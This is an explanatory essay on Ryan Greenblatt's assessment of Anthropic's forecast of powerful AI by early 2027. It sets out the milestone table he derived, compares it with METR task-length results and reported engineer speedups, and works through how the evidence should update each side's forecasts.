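In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research) gave this about a 6% chance. Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had made almost no earlier predictions that could be checked. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025, but Greenblatt thought this hadn't happened and that lines of code were a poor measure.

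He therefore worked out what Anthropic should expect. He kept the sequence of events in *AI 2027*, shortened the timeline to about 60% of its length so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027, and worked backward. In this timeline, "speedup" means how much faster AI makes the company's research engineers.

| | Speedup | Engineering tasks AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day |
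| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all the engineering | |

Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March row. The two forecasts diverge within months, so people could learn something well before the deadline. Questions like these can work because people's dates for advanced AI sometimes correlate with their benchmark forecasts. In a survey about 2025, Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores.

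On task length, progress has been faster than Greenblatt expected. He extrapolated METR's trend to 16-hour tasks at 50% reliability and 3-hour tasks at 80% by the end of 2026, and METR had measured both by May. He guessed that tasks inside an AI company are about twice as hard as METR's, so 16 hours on METR's scale would correspond to one working day there. By that measure, AI reached the March row about when Anthropic forecast and about seven months before Greenblatt expected. The June row would correspond to about 160 hours on METR's scale, ten times the most its tasks can measure.

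The speedup is even harder to check. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos typically multiplied their productivity by 4, while Greenblatt put the true figure at about 1.6 (both numbers are in Todd's essay). The staff's figure would be ahead of the June row, and Greenblatt's would be below the March row. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain. Greenblatt had warned that people might struggle to agree on the speedup, and both he and Anthropic have made forecasts about what they are measuring.

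He also wrote down how the results should change people's minds. If the June row came true, he would raise his 6% to about 15%. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than in the table, he would move his dates earlier, and he thought Anthropic should probably move its dates later. The task lengths measured so far may fit this middle case.

The method works only for someone who expects fairly smooth progress, as Greenblatt assumed Anthropic did. If a forecaster instead expects one breakthrough in early 2027, being wrong on every row doesn't count against their forecast. Greenblatt thought powerful AI probably wouldn't arrive so soon without such a breakthrough. He estimated that breakthroughs that break the trend in automating software happen roughly once every ten years, which gives about a 13% chance of one in the 16 months he was considering. His 6% estimate also allows for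 the possibility that even a breakthrough wouldn't be enough.

Greenblatt proposed to count Anthropic's prediction as false if AI clearly can't automate AI research and comparable work by the start of July 2027. Anthropic stated no probability, so he assumed 50%. On that assumption, the evidence would favor Greenblatt by 1.9 to 1 (0.9 bits) if the prediction turned out false, and Anthropic by more than 8 to 1 if it came true.
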